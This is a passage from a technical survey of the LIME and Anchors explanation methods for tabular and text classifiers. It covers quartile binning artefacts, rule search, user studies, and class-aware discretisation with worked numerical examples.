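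As with text, the proof requires far more rows than anyone uses. For ten columns, four bins and outputs between 0 and 1, it requires more than 10¹⁷ rows. The evidence for the formula at 5,000 rows comes from experiments. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, and the weights clustered around the predicted values.

Several of the results are reassuring. For a linear model, a column's weight is its coefficient λⱼ multiplied by the difference between the average value in the instance's bin and the average in the other bins. The bandwidth and the other columns don't affect this weight. More generally, if a model adds up a separate function of each column, each column's weight depends only on its own function.

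LIME can rank a column above another that has a larger coefficient. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 2x₂, with both columns spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the instance is in the top bin of x₁ and the third bin of x₂. LIME gives x₁ a weight of 0.50 and x₂ a weight of 0.33. This ranking is reasonable for explaining what sets the instance apart from the others, but wrong for showing which column the model responds to more strongly. SHAP also measures a departure from the average. For a linear model, its value is λⱼ times the difference between the instance's xⱼ and the mean, so it distinguishes 0.51 from 0.74, which LIME cannot do because both fall in the same bin.

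For any bounded classifier, LIME gives columns that the classifier never uses a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on wine data with a model that ignored the last six columns. The result depends on LIME drawing each column independently. If a lender's classifier uses income but not postcode, and people in certain postcodes earn more, a surrogate fitted to real rows could attribute part of income's effect to postcode. This doesn't happen with LIME's rows, because income and postcode are unrelated in them. The drawback is that drawing columns independently produces implausible rows, such as a 19-year-old with a surgeon's salary.

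Explanations are also stable under small changes to the classifier. If every output changes by at most 0.01, each weight changes by at most 0.02, because a weight is the difference between two averages.

### Weights that vanish

A column can matter a great deal to a linear model and still get a weight of zero. This happens whenever the average value in the instance's bin equals the average of the other bins' averages. With f(x) = x and x = 0.55, as before, four bins give a weight of +0.17. With five equal bins, the instance falls in the middle bin, from 0.4 to 0.6, which averages 0.5. The other four also average 0.5, so the weight is zero, whatever the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg reproduced this with a ten-column linear model and a centrally placed instance, where going from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero. They object that changing the bins should not remove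 a meaningful column from the explanation.

An odd number of bins makes the problem easy to see, but skewed data can also cause it with quartiles. Suppose the incomes LIME draws from the four bins average 12,000, 30,000, 49,000 and 105,000. The first, second and fourth bins together average (12,000 + 30,000 + 105,000)/3 = 49,000, the same as the third. If the classifier's output rises in proportion to income, everyone in the third bin, which covers 40,000 to 60,000, will receive an explanation in which income has no influence. An applicant who earns 45,000 could be refused because of income, and the weights would not show it.

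Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had earlier found, in *Explaining the Explainer*, that the bandwidth could have the same effect. Their model had ten columns but used only two, as 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a bandwidth of 1, the weights of those two columns were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. At 0.53, the second weight disappeared but the first did not. They used a simplified LIME that weights rows by their actual distance from the instance. In the default version, which weights them by the number of mismatched bins, no bandwidth can cancel a linear model's weight.

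In the default version, changing the bandwidth can change the sign of a weight for non-linear models, as it can for text. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth for a non-linear model of wine quality, and one of the first four weights changed sign. They advise a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory for tables, while Mardaoui and Garreau judged the default for text less favourably. If the bandwidth is too small, the ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

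### High income, low savings

Decision trees and random forests divide the table into boxes and give each box its own output. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's weights for such models can be large at points where the model is completely flat. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if an applicant is in the top quarter for both income and savings, and 0 otherwise. At the default bandwidth, their formulas give these weights:

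| Applicant | Output | Weight of income bin | Weight of savings bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| top income, top savings | 1 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| top income, bottom savings | 0 | +0.23 | −0.11 |
| bottom income, bottom savings | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The second applicant would be refused at any income, yet income has the largest weight in that row of the table. This is because the applicant shares an income bin with the box where the output is 1, and half of LIME's comparison consists of rows from that bin, including those with high savings.

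Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as an artefact. LIME's weights are meant to describe the classifier near one person, and near this person they are misleading. One could still defend the +0.23 as a correct statement about applicants in general, since those with a high income do get more approvals. The effect should be weaker in tables with many columns, where such alignments are less common. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that a distance based on the actual values as well as matching bins might reduce it.

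### Merged bins and chosen samples

The information lost in binarisation, which Sokol and Flach describe, grows quickly with the number of columns. Ten columns with four bins each divide a table into 1,048,576 boxes, but the surrogate receives only 1,024 different vectors of 0s and 1s. The vector of ten zeros represents 59,049 boxes, even if the classifier's predictions differ widely between them.

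In the one-column example, a surrogate with a separate input for each of the four bins could account for 94% of the variation in f(x) = x. With the single input "same bin as the instance", and with all rows weighted equally, it accounts for 56% when the instance is in an outer bin and 6% when it is in an inner one. Cutting the column into bins loses little here, and most of the loss comes from merging the other three bins.

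Merging also makes the weights depend on which rows represent "outside the bin", even when the classifier, the cuts and the instance stay the same. For x = 0.6 and f(x) = x, with the usual four bins, suppose someone chooses the outside rows by hand. If 80% come from the bottom bin and 10% from each of the other two, those rows average 0.225 and the weight is +0.40. If 80% come from the top bin instead, they average 0.75 and the weight is −0.13.

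Sokol and Flach derive the general dependence for an unweighted least-squares surrogate, a bare version of LIME. With two columns and no intercept, the weights θ₁ and θ₂ solve

θ₁ + a × θ₂ = m₁

b × θ₁ + θ₂ = m₂

Here m₁ is the average output of all rows in the instance's bin for column 1, and a is the share of those rows that are also in its bin for column 2. m₂ and b are the same with the columns exchanged. The weights depend on nothing else about the bins. In their toy data set, one grid of cuts ignores the classifier and another follows its boundary. The first grid gives a = 1/2 and b = 1/3, and adding six rows in the right places gives the second grid the same shares. If the average outputs also agree, the two grids produce identical explanations, so a reader cannot tell from the weights whether the cuts were related to the classifier. With an intercept, the weights also depend on the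 overall average and the size of each bin, and they remain just as dependent on the sample.

A person who wants to mislead has less freedom with the default software, because LIME samples the bins itself, each equally often. But the user still supplies the data set from which LIME calculates the bin boundaries. An income of 31,000 may be in the top quarter of a data set of students and in the bottom quarter of a data set of surgeons. If the classifier's output rises with income, independently of the other columns, the weight is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Both weights are calculated correctly, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The explanation includes the income range but not the comparison group, so anyone relying on a LIME weight should ask which data set was used.

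Sokol and Flach also conclude that cutting a column into more than three bins is not necessarily useful. Once the rows are fixed, only the two cuts on either side of the instance affect the weights. In LIME the other cuts still have some effect, because they determine how often it draws a value from each part of the column.

### The case for quartiles

Quartiles are still a sensible default for software that must work on any table without supervision, because they require no calls to the classifier and no decisions from the user. Each bin holds about a quarter of the data, which isn't guaranteed with equal-width bins. If one applicant earns a million, four equal bins of 250,000 will put nearly everyone else in the first. Quartiles also don't depend on the scale of measurement, so recording income in thousands, or as a logarithm, doesn't change who falls in each bin.

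The resulting atoms are easy to put into words. "Your income is in the second quarter" needs no technical knowledge, and even the exact range is a short phrase. LIME uses the same cuts for everyone, so an adviser can compare two applicants' explanations line by line. Sokol and Flach grant that people often need to lose some detail in order to understand, but they object to reusing the cuts, which they compare to laying the outlines of objects in one photograph over another.

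Bins also put the columns on the same scale, since every input to the surrogate is 0 or 1. Sokol and colleagues ran a surrogate without bins on an artificial data set with two columns and obtained weights of −1.10 and 0.69, which they say carry no particular meaning. Without bins, the method also loses the locality that comes from keeping only the instance's own ranges, so it relies on distance weights alone for locality.

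Stability is a more mixed benefit. Two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, and a small correction to a recorded income usually leaves the explanation unchanged. But the explanation jumps when a value crosses a cut. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why other researchers found LIME unstable for nearly identical inputs. The surrogate also has one value for the whole box, so it cannot match a classifier whose output varies inside it, as we saw with the step classifier.

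Quartiles work poorly for some columns. If 80% of applicants have no capital gains, all three quartiles are 0, so a gain of 100 falls in the same bin as a gain of 90,000.

### Current software and recent variants

LIME's table explainer still bins values by quartile by default, according to a copy of its documentation from June 2026. The source code, in *lime tabular*, also includes deciles, an "entropy" method and user-defined bins. Deciles would solve the step example because one of the cuts happens to fall at 0.3. The weight becomes −0.78 for the point 0.27 and +0.33 for 0.45. They would not help with a step at 0.35, and each bin would receive only about 500 of the 5,000 rows, which makes the averages noisier. Sokol and Flach found that cuts learned by a decision tree separate the outputs better than quartiles do, and with far fewer regions.

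LIME has changed how it draws values. The clipping that Sokol and colleagues described in 2019 moves every value outside the bin to the nearest edge, where the values pile up. According to its *Releases*, LIME switched to the truncated Gaussian, which avoids this, and added an option to sample around the instance.

Other toolkits mostly inherit these choices. InterpretML, a Python library for explaining models, passes the user's settings to the original package. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same explainer but sets the bandwidth to 25. In a table with ten columns, a row that matches the instance in no column then still has a weight of 0.99, so distance has almost no effect. Seldon's *alibi.utils.discretizer*, part of another explanation library, also cuts at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by default. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two exceptions. The R package localModel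 makes new bins for each instance, and iml uses no bins.

There is little evidence on whether the bins improve the fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a classifier's outputs LIME's surrogate accounts for, giving closer rows more weight. The median was 0.545 with the original numbers and 0.620 with LIME's own bins. The gain is modest, and it comes from using ranges instead of numbers, which changes what is being explained. The score was also a poor indicator of changes in the explanation. When the study coarsened the inputs, the median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even in a condition where the weight of age moved by more than LIME's normal variation between runs.

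*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the choice of surrogate as the main focus of research on LIME variants, and it contributes a more flexible surrogate. Such a surrogate can combine the atoms in ways that a weighted sum cannot. But if its only input for income is still "same quarter as the applicant", it will also give 0.27 and 0.45 the same explanation.

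## If-then rules from the same atoms: Anchors

A reader can't tell from a list of weights which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about films, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the first sentence. A reader who sees only that explanation may expect "not" to make any review more positive, which is wrong for the second sentence. Anchors uses the same atoms to build a rule for the first sentence, which is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the classifier almost always returns "positive". A reader can check whether a new sentence contains both words, and if it doesn't, the rule makes no prediction.

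### Precise first, then broad

An anchor is a rule A that is true of the explained instance and has a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. A program can only estimate precision from samples, so the formal problem allows a small probability δ of error:

maximise coverage(A), subject to P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, point out that a rule can be so specific that only the explained instance satisfies it. Such a rule is perfectly precise but useless. In that version, they looked for the precise rule with the fewest atoms, using length as a proxy for the reader's effort.

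The official software for text also minimises rule length. Measuring coverage requires a collection of real texts, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, note that one may not be available when someone needs an explanation. Length is a rough substitute for coverage because shorter rules tend to cover more texts, but the one-word rule "exquisite" may well cover fewer reviews than "great, food".

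On tabular data, Anchors avoids many of the implausible rows that LIME creates. It takes a whole row from a data set and overwrites only the columns that the rule mentions, so the other columns keep values that occurred together in the data.

### Growing a rule

The simplest version of the search builds one rule, atom by atom:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It forms candidates by adding each unused atom in turn. For "This movie is not bad", the first round has five one-word candidates.
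3. It samples perturbations that satisfy each candidate, sends them to the classifier and keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
4. It stops if that candidate's precision is above τ with enough confidence. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Step 3 takes most of the computation, because every sample requires a call to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each perturbation is a play. The reward is 1 if the classifier returns the original prediction and 0 if not.

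Ribeiro and colleagues use an existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step it samples the candidate with the highest average so far and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the first candidate's lower bound by no more than a tolerance, which they set to 0.1. Most samples therefore go to candidates that are close to the best, and few go to a clearly imprecise one such as "This".

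The "KL" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from which the algorithm calculates its intervals. These intervals are much tighter for precisions near 1 than those of the workshop version, which used a general result called Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the classifier has returned the original prediction for every sample of a rule. If the rule's true precision were 0.95, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same confidence would take 600 samples. (KL-LUCB needs more than 59 in practice, because it allows for the many comparisons it makes.)

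A drawback of building a single rule is that the search cannot undo an early choice. Consider a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "great" and at least two of "fresh", "friendly", "quick" and "cheap". The review being explained contains all seven words once, and a perturbation keeps each word outside the rule with probability one half. In the first round, "great" has a precision of 0.77 and "not" and "bad" have 0.67 each, so the search picks "great". Adding "fresh" raises the precision to 0.91, which is still too low, and adding "friendly" raises it to 1. The search returns this three-word rule, although the two-word rule "not, bad" also has a precision of 1.

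Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates of each length. The search would keep "not" after the first round and find "not, bad" in the second. It drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

### When no rule is precise enough

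Ribeiro and colleagues say that the search always ends, because a rule that exactly matches the instance is always a valid anchor. This is true for words, since keeping every word reproduces the original text, but not always for numeric columns cut into bins.

Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* cuts numeric columns at the quartiles, as LIME does by default. The earlier classifier outputs 1 when x is above 0.3, and the values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The point 0.27 gets the output 0, but most of its bin, from 0.25 to 0.5, gets the output 1, so the rule "x is between 0.25 and 0.5" has a precision of only 0.2 for this point. No range built from the quartile cuts reaches a precision of 0.95 for 0.27 or for 0.45, which gets the output 1. The best range for 0.27 is "x is at most 0.5", with a precision of 0.6, and the best for 0.45 is "x is above 0.25", with 0.93.

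Seldon's documentation page *anchor tabular* warns that quantile bins can make the minimum precision unreachable, in which case the software returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that fell short. Users should therefore check the reported precision before relying on a rule. LIME gave the points 0.27 and 0.45 the same weight without any such warning. The remedy is to change the bin boundaries, and Lopardo and colleagues mention a variant of Anchors that learns them from the classes.

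### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated users, who see one explanation and apply it to new cases. With Anchors, the user predicts only when the rule applies. It is less obvious how someone would use LIME's weights on a new case, so the researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user. One applies the weights to every case, and the other predicts only when the weights give a probability above a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold on the test data until the precision matched that of Anchors, which a real user could not do.

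The experiments used three tables of data and three types of classifier. These are the results, in per cent, for a classifier made of 400 decision trees. Adult is a widely used set of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data set | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME on every case | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
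| Adult | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Re-arrest after prison | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Loans | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

Anchors is designed to find rules with precision above 0.95 and LIME is not, which largely explains the difference in precision. Still, the precision carried over to new cases. Neither method was consistently better on coverage.

A single rule covers few people, but a well-chosen set can cover many. Ten rules, chosen to cover as many people as possible between them, covered about half of the re-arrest data. In the workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had covered 65% of the Adult dataset with two rules.

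### The 2018 user study

The user study had 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They first looked at ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations and then guessed its output for ten new people. They made ten more guesses after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one data set and Anchors explanations for the other. They were told to guess only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. Precision is the percentage of guesses that were correct, and coverage is the percentage of cases in which the student made a guess.

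| Explanations seen | Precision, Adult | Precision, re-arrest | Coverage, Adult | Coverage, re-arrest | Seconds per guess, Adult | Seconds per guess, re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 83.1 | 79.6 | 63.5 | 29.8 | 35.7 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 24.6 |
| One from Anchors | 100.0 | 97.8 | 43.1 | 24.6 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 63.1 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
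| Two from Anchors | 87.4 | 95.8 | 62.3 | 45.4 | 10.5 | 19.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that rules give people higher precision with less effort. People took less time with rules in every comparison. The precision results are more mixed, because LIME did about as well after one explanation on the re-arrest data and after two on Adult.

Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all cases that students got right. After one explanation on Adult, this was about 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors. But students with LIME were wrong in about 28% of cases, while students with Anchors were never wrong. The rule mainly helped students recognize when not to guess. This matters a great deal if a wrong guess is harmful, but less if the aim is to be right as often as possible.

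For a system that answers questions about pictures, the students' precision on two pictures was 93.0% and 98.9% with Anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors, and many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights. The explanations were similar in size, since LIME showed at most five terms and the rules had one to five atoms. But the study was small. With half the students in each condition, each method's figure for Adult or the re-arrest data is based on about 130 cases. Students of machine learning are also not typical of the people who receive automated decisions.

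### A fifth "very"

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether Anchors finds the right words when the classifier is simple enough that the right words are known. They analysed a simplified version that checks every possible rule, keeps the shortest ones that are precise enough and returns the most precise of these. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, whereas the default text software for Anchors treats each occurrence separately. Each occurrence outside the rule has a probability of one half of being replaced by the placeholder, independently of the others.

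This explains why a fifth "very" can remove a word from the rule when the classifier needs both "very" and "good". Suppose the review has one "good" and m copies of "very". Under the rule "good", the prediction changes only if all m copies disappear, so

precision("good") = 1 − (1/2)^m

The default tolerance is 0.05, which corresponds to a precision floor of 0.95. With four copies of "very", the chance of losing them all is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the tolerance, so the rule has to include "very". With five copies, the chance is 1/32, or about 0.031, and "good" is enough on its own. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official software 100 times on each version of the review, and "very" usually disappeared from the rule at the fifth copy. With a stricter tolerance of 0.01, "very" would stay in the rule at six copies and drop out at seven.

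The classifier depends on "very" equally in both reviews. A reader who sees "good, therefore positive, with a precision of 0.97" will expect the classifier to label "good soup" as positive, but it won't. The precision is correct for perturbed copies of the explained review, nearly all of which still contain a "very", but it doesn't apply to other reviews that contain "good".

If a rule leaves out several required words, its precision is the product of one such term per word. Two words that each appear five times give 0.969 × 0.969 = 0.938, so the rule can leave out one but not both.

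More reassuringly, if the classifier ignores a word, the simplified version of Anchors never includes it in a rule, though the official software sometimes does. Lopardo and colleagues also considered classifiers with the same structure as the small "food" tree in the section on LIME. For a review that contains "food", "about" and "everything", the rule is simply "food". This rule is always correct and easy to apply, but unlike LIME's weights, it leaves out "about" and "everything", which together produce the same output.

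### Coefficients and gradients

A linear classifier adds up a score for each word and returns "positive" if the total is above 0. For such a classifier, the simplified version of Anchors ranks words by their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency, the part of TF-IDF that is high for rare words. It adds words to the rule starting with the most positive, until the rule is precise enough. Lopardo and colleagues proved this for an approximation of the precision that becomes accurate for long texts, under a condition on the classifier's constant term. Words that count against the prediction never enter the rule.

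Suppose the constant is −0.75 and a review contains "great" (+2), "fresh" (+1.5), "nice" (+1), 15 words worth +0.5 each and 15 worth −0.5 each, all occurring once. The classifier returns "positive", and these are the precisions of some possible rules:

| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| "great" | 0.94 |
| "great" and one word worth +0.5 | 0.96 |
| "great, nice" | 0.97 |
| "great, fresh" | 0.99 |

The simplified version returns "great, fresh". The official software may return any of the last three rules because it doesn't look for the most precise of the short ones. Its rule can therefore include a minor word and leave out "fresh", and two runs on the same review can give different rules.

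The experiments show the same effect. Lopardo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on three collections of reviews and compared each rule with an equally long list of the most influential words. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews from IMDB. For reviews where the classifier's confidence was below 75%, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively. When the classifier is very confident, many short rules are precise enough and the choice among them is close to random, so the words in such a rule are not a reliable guide to the main reasons for the prediction.

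A neural network is approximately linear near any one input. The gradient measures how quickly the network's output rises as each input value rises, so it can take the place of the coefficients. Lopardo and colleagues tested this on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 on all positive reviews, and from 0.68 to 0.83 on those with confidence below 75%. They suggest that someone with access to the network could use the gradient to get similar explanations faster. The result for neural networks is empirical rather than proved. The networks also took TF-IDF values as input, so word order had no effect on them.

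### Rules for almost nobody

A rule can meet the precision floor and still be of little use to anyone but the person it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from Adult. The classifier predicts that a man earns more than $50,000, but with a probability of only 0.57, so almost any change to his record reverses the prediction. His rule has nine conditions:

- his country is the United States
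- his capital loss is low
- he is white
- his relationship status is "husband"
- he is married
- he is older than 28 and at most 37
- he is male
- he is a high-school graduate
- he has a blue-collar occupation

His record has only 12 attributes, so the rule repeats most of it. The rule shows that the prediction depends on a very specific combination of conditions, but not which of them favour a high income and which count against it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME's weights may be preferable in such cases.

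In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) ran Anchors on two other people from Adult. One rule predicts a low income for people who have at most a college education and a marital status "above 1.00", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37. The other predicts a high income from five conditions on education, occupation, weekly hours, relationship and age. Its precision is almost the same, 0.96, but its coverage is only 0.01, so the two rules would seem equally informative to someone who saw only their precision.

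These rules are also hard to read because conditions such as "occupation is at most 3.00" treat the code numbers of categories as quantities. The reader needs the code book to find out which occupations the condition includes, and those occupations may have nothing in common except neighbouring codes.

Two rules with different predictions can also apply to the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, because both rules would have to be precise. They recommend investigating further if it happens, and perhaps raising the precision floor. Even a floor of 0.99 would allow exceptions, because ruling them out requires a logical check of the classifier rather than sampling.

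### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors takes a long time to run when each call to the classifier is slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used it to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified the sentiment of film reviews. The original search took an average of 513 seconds per review.

MAnchors saves time by starting its search from a rule found for an earlier review. When it explains a review from scratch, it stores the unfinished rule from the point where the search reached a precision of 0.8, because a short, general rule is more likely to suit other reviews. For each new review, the program looks for a similar stored review and, if it finds one, replaces each word of the stored rule with the closest word in the new review. For example, "best" in "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" could become "nice" in "He was really nice today and helped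 me a lot". The usual search then adds words until the precision reaches 0.95.

| Classifier and task | Seconds, Anchors | Seconds, MAnchors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, sentiment | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74 |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69 |
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11 |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92 |

The largest gain was for Llama 3, where MAnchors needed 87% fewer samples. Yu and colleagues explain that sampling takes up less of the total time when the classifier is faster. On two further tasks with another language model, Gemma-2-2B, the speed-ups were 4.56× and 2.91×.

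Borrowing words from earlier explanations also gives the reader longer rules that apply to fewer reviews. Rules for Llama 3 grew from an average of 4.34 words to 5.39, because borrowed words that don't quite suit the new review stay in the rule and the search has to add others to compensate. Coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and on one of the Gemma tasks it fell from 0.17 to 0.13. A rule can now also depend on which reviews the program explained earlier, so the same review may get different explanations on two machines.

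The settings also make these results hard to compare with the 2018 results. Yu and colleagues report δ = 0.6, which by their definition requires 40% confidence that a rule reaches the precision floor. Ribeiro and colleagues used δ = 0.05, which requires 95% confidence. A stricter setting would require more samples for both methods, which could make the speed-up larger or smaller.

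## Thresholds learned from the classifier or the data

Neither LIME nor Anchors could describe the classifier that outputs 1 when x is above 0.3, because no quartile cut falls at 0.3. Class-aware discretisation places the cuts where the labels change, by sorting a column's values along with their labels and looking for cuts that leave mostly one label in each bin. With a single cut at 0.3, LIME would assign weights of −1 and +1 to the points 0.27 and 0.45, and Anchors would find a perfectly precise rule for each.

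When thresholds are learned for an explanation, the labels should be the classifier's outputs, because the true outcomes in the data may change at a different point. Suppose a lender's classifier rejects every applicant under 25, but defaults become rare only after 30. A threshold learned from the defaults would fall at 30, and the explanation would miss the classifier's boundary at 25.

### When a cut is worth making

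A program could always separate the labels perfectly by cutting between every pair of neighbouring values, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Fayyad and Irani (1993), in *Multi-Interval Discretization of Continuous-Valued Attributes for Classification Learning*, derived one from the minimum description length principle, which favours the description of the data that takes the fewest bits in total. A cut makes the labels on each side more uniform, so they take fewer bits to describe, but describing the cut also takes bits, so a cut is worth making only if it saves more bits than it adds.

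The test measures how mixed a set S of labels is by its entropy:

Ent(S) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each label in S and the sum runs over the labels. The entropy is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. If a cut divides the N cases of S into S₁ and S₂, with N₁ and N₂ cases, the gain is the resulting fall in average entropy:

Gain = Ent(S) − (N₁/N) Ent(S₁) − (N₂/N) Ent(S₂)

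The program takes the cut with the highest gain. Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami (1995), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features*, give the condition for rejecting it:

Gain < (log₂(N − 1) + Δ)/N

Δ = log₂(3ᵏ − 2) − [k Ent(S) − k₁ Ent(S₁) − k₂ Ent(S₂)]

Here k, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of different labels in S, S₁ and S₂. log₂(N − 1) is the number of bits needed to specify which of the N − 1 gaps contains the cut, and Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the labels on each side.

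Suppose eight loan applicants, sorted by income, have the labels NNNNYYYY, where N is a denial and Y is a grant. A cut between the fourth and fifth applicants reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the gain is 1 bit. Δ is log₂ 7 − 2 = 0.81, and the required gain is (2.81 + 0.81)/8 = 0.45 bits. The gain exceeds this, so the program makes the cut, usually at the midpoint between the fourth and fifth incomes.

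Swapping the two middle applicants gives NNNYNYYY. One of the two best cuts comes after the third applicant. The left side is pure, but the right side, YNYYY, has an entropy of 0.72, so the gain is 1 − (5/8) × 0.72 = 0.55. Δ rises to 2.81 − (2 − 2 × 0.72) = 2.25, and the required gain is (2.81 + 2.25)/8 = 0.63. The gain is too small, so the program makes no cut. Income remains a single bin, and an explanation built from these bins cannot include a condition on income.

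| Labels in order of income | Best gain | Required gain | Cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNNNYYYY | 1.00 | 0.45 | yes |
| NNNYNYYY | 0.55 | 0.63 | no |
| NNNNNNNY | 0.54 | 0.57 | no |
| NNNNNNYYNNYYYYYY | 0.55 | 0.38 | yes |

In the last row, each applicant from the second row appears twice. The gain is the same, but the test requires less gain when there are 16 cases. After accepting a cut, the program repeats the search on each side, and in this example it accepts no further cuts. The number of bins therefore depends on the column, whereas quartiles are always meant to give four.

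The test examines one column at a time, so it can miss a boundary that depends on two. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm when exactly one of two sensors reads above 50, and each sensor reads above 50 half the time, independently of the other. The classifier then raises an alarm half the time whether the first sensor reads above or below 50. Apart from chance variation, no cut on either sensor has any gain, so both columns remain uncut even though the classifier depends only on them. Dougherty and colleagues call for methods that choose the bins for all columns together, but did not test any.

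Fayyad and Irani reported that their multi-interval cuts led to better decision trees on several real data sets. Dougherty and colleagues then applied the test to whole columns before training, on 16 data sets, and compared it with simpler bins. They used two kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, which estimates probabilities for each column separately and multiplies them, and C4.5, which grows a decision tree. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

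| Preparation of numeric columns | Naive Bayes | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.57 | 82.25 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 83.00 | 81.84 |
| Description-length cuts | 83.97 | 83.26 |

Most of the improvement for naive Bayes comes from binning itself, and the class-aware cuts add only about one point. With C4.5, the class-aware cuts never reduced accuracy significantly on any data set. This is surprising, because C4.5 can choose new thresholds at every branch, while the prepared columns offered only a few fixed ones. A few well-placed thresholds evidently preserved most of the information these classifiers use. But the comparison measured accuracy on true labels, not fidelity to another classifier, and it did not include quartiles.

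### Class-aware cuts in Anchors

Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020), in *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, added the description-length cuts to Anchors, which already offered quartiles, deciles and an entropy method that uses the classifier's outputs. The entropy method could still lead to long rules, and the description-length test produces fewer bins.

They scored each rule by F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and its normalised coverage. Normalised coverage is the rule's coverage divided by the share of inputs that receive the explained prediction. If a classifier grants 40% of loans and a rule covers 20% of applicants, the rule's normalised coverage is 0.5, and its F1 would be 0.67 if it were perfectly precise. The table gives the results for a random forest on three artificial data sets and two real ones. Length is the average number of conditions in a rule. The Titanic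 data set concerns which passengers survived.

| Data set | F1, quartiles | F1, entropy | F1, description length | Length, quartiles | Length, description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circles | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3.69 | 2.39 |
| Moons | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 2.49 | 2.46 |
| Titanic | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 3.52 | 2.58 |
| Adult | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 6.77 | 7.21 |

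On Titanic, the class-aware cuts more than doubled the score and shortened the rules by about one condition. On Adult, quartiles were better with all four classifiers, clearly so for the forest but by only 0.02 for two of the others. Class-aware cuts are therefore worth trying, but they may not help.

The experiments also provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. Delaunay and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier, but for every data set except Adult, all four have the same scores to two decimals. They attribute the identical scores on the artificial data to the classifiers behaving alike. This is hard to understand for the circles data, where one ring of points lies inside another, because one of the classifiers was a logistic regression. A plain logistic regression draws a straight boundary, which cannot separate the rings. It is safer to treat the table as five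 comparisons than as part of a set of twenty.

### Eighty leaves against 441 cells

Sokol and Flach measured the quality of the bins directly, before any rule or weight entered the picture. Quartile cuts on every column divide a table into cells, and a decision tree divides it into leaves. For each division, they calculated how mixed the labels were in each cell or leaf and averaged the results, counting larger groups more. For numeric labels such as house prices, "mixed" means the variance within the group. If n is the number of rows and nᵢ the number in group i, then

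impurity = Σ (nᵢ/n) × variance of the labels in group i

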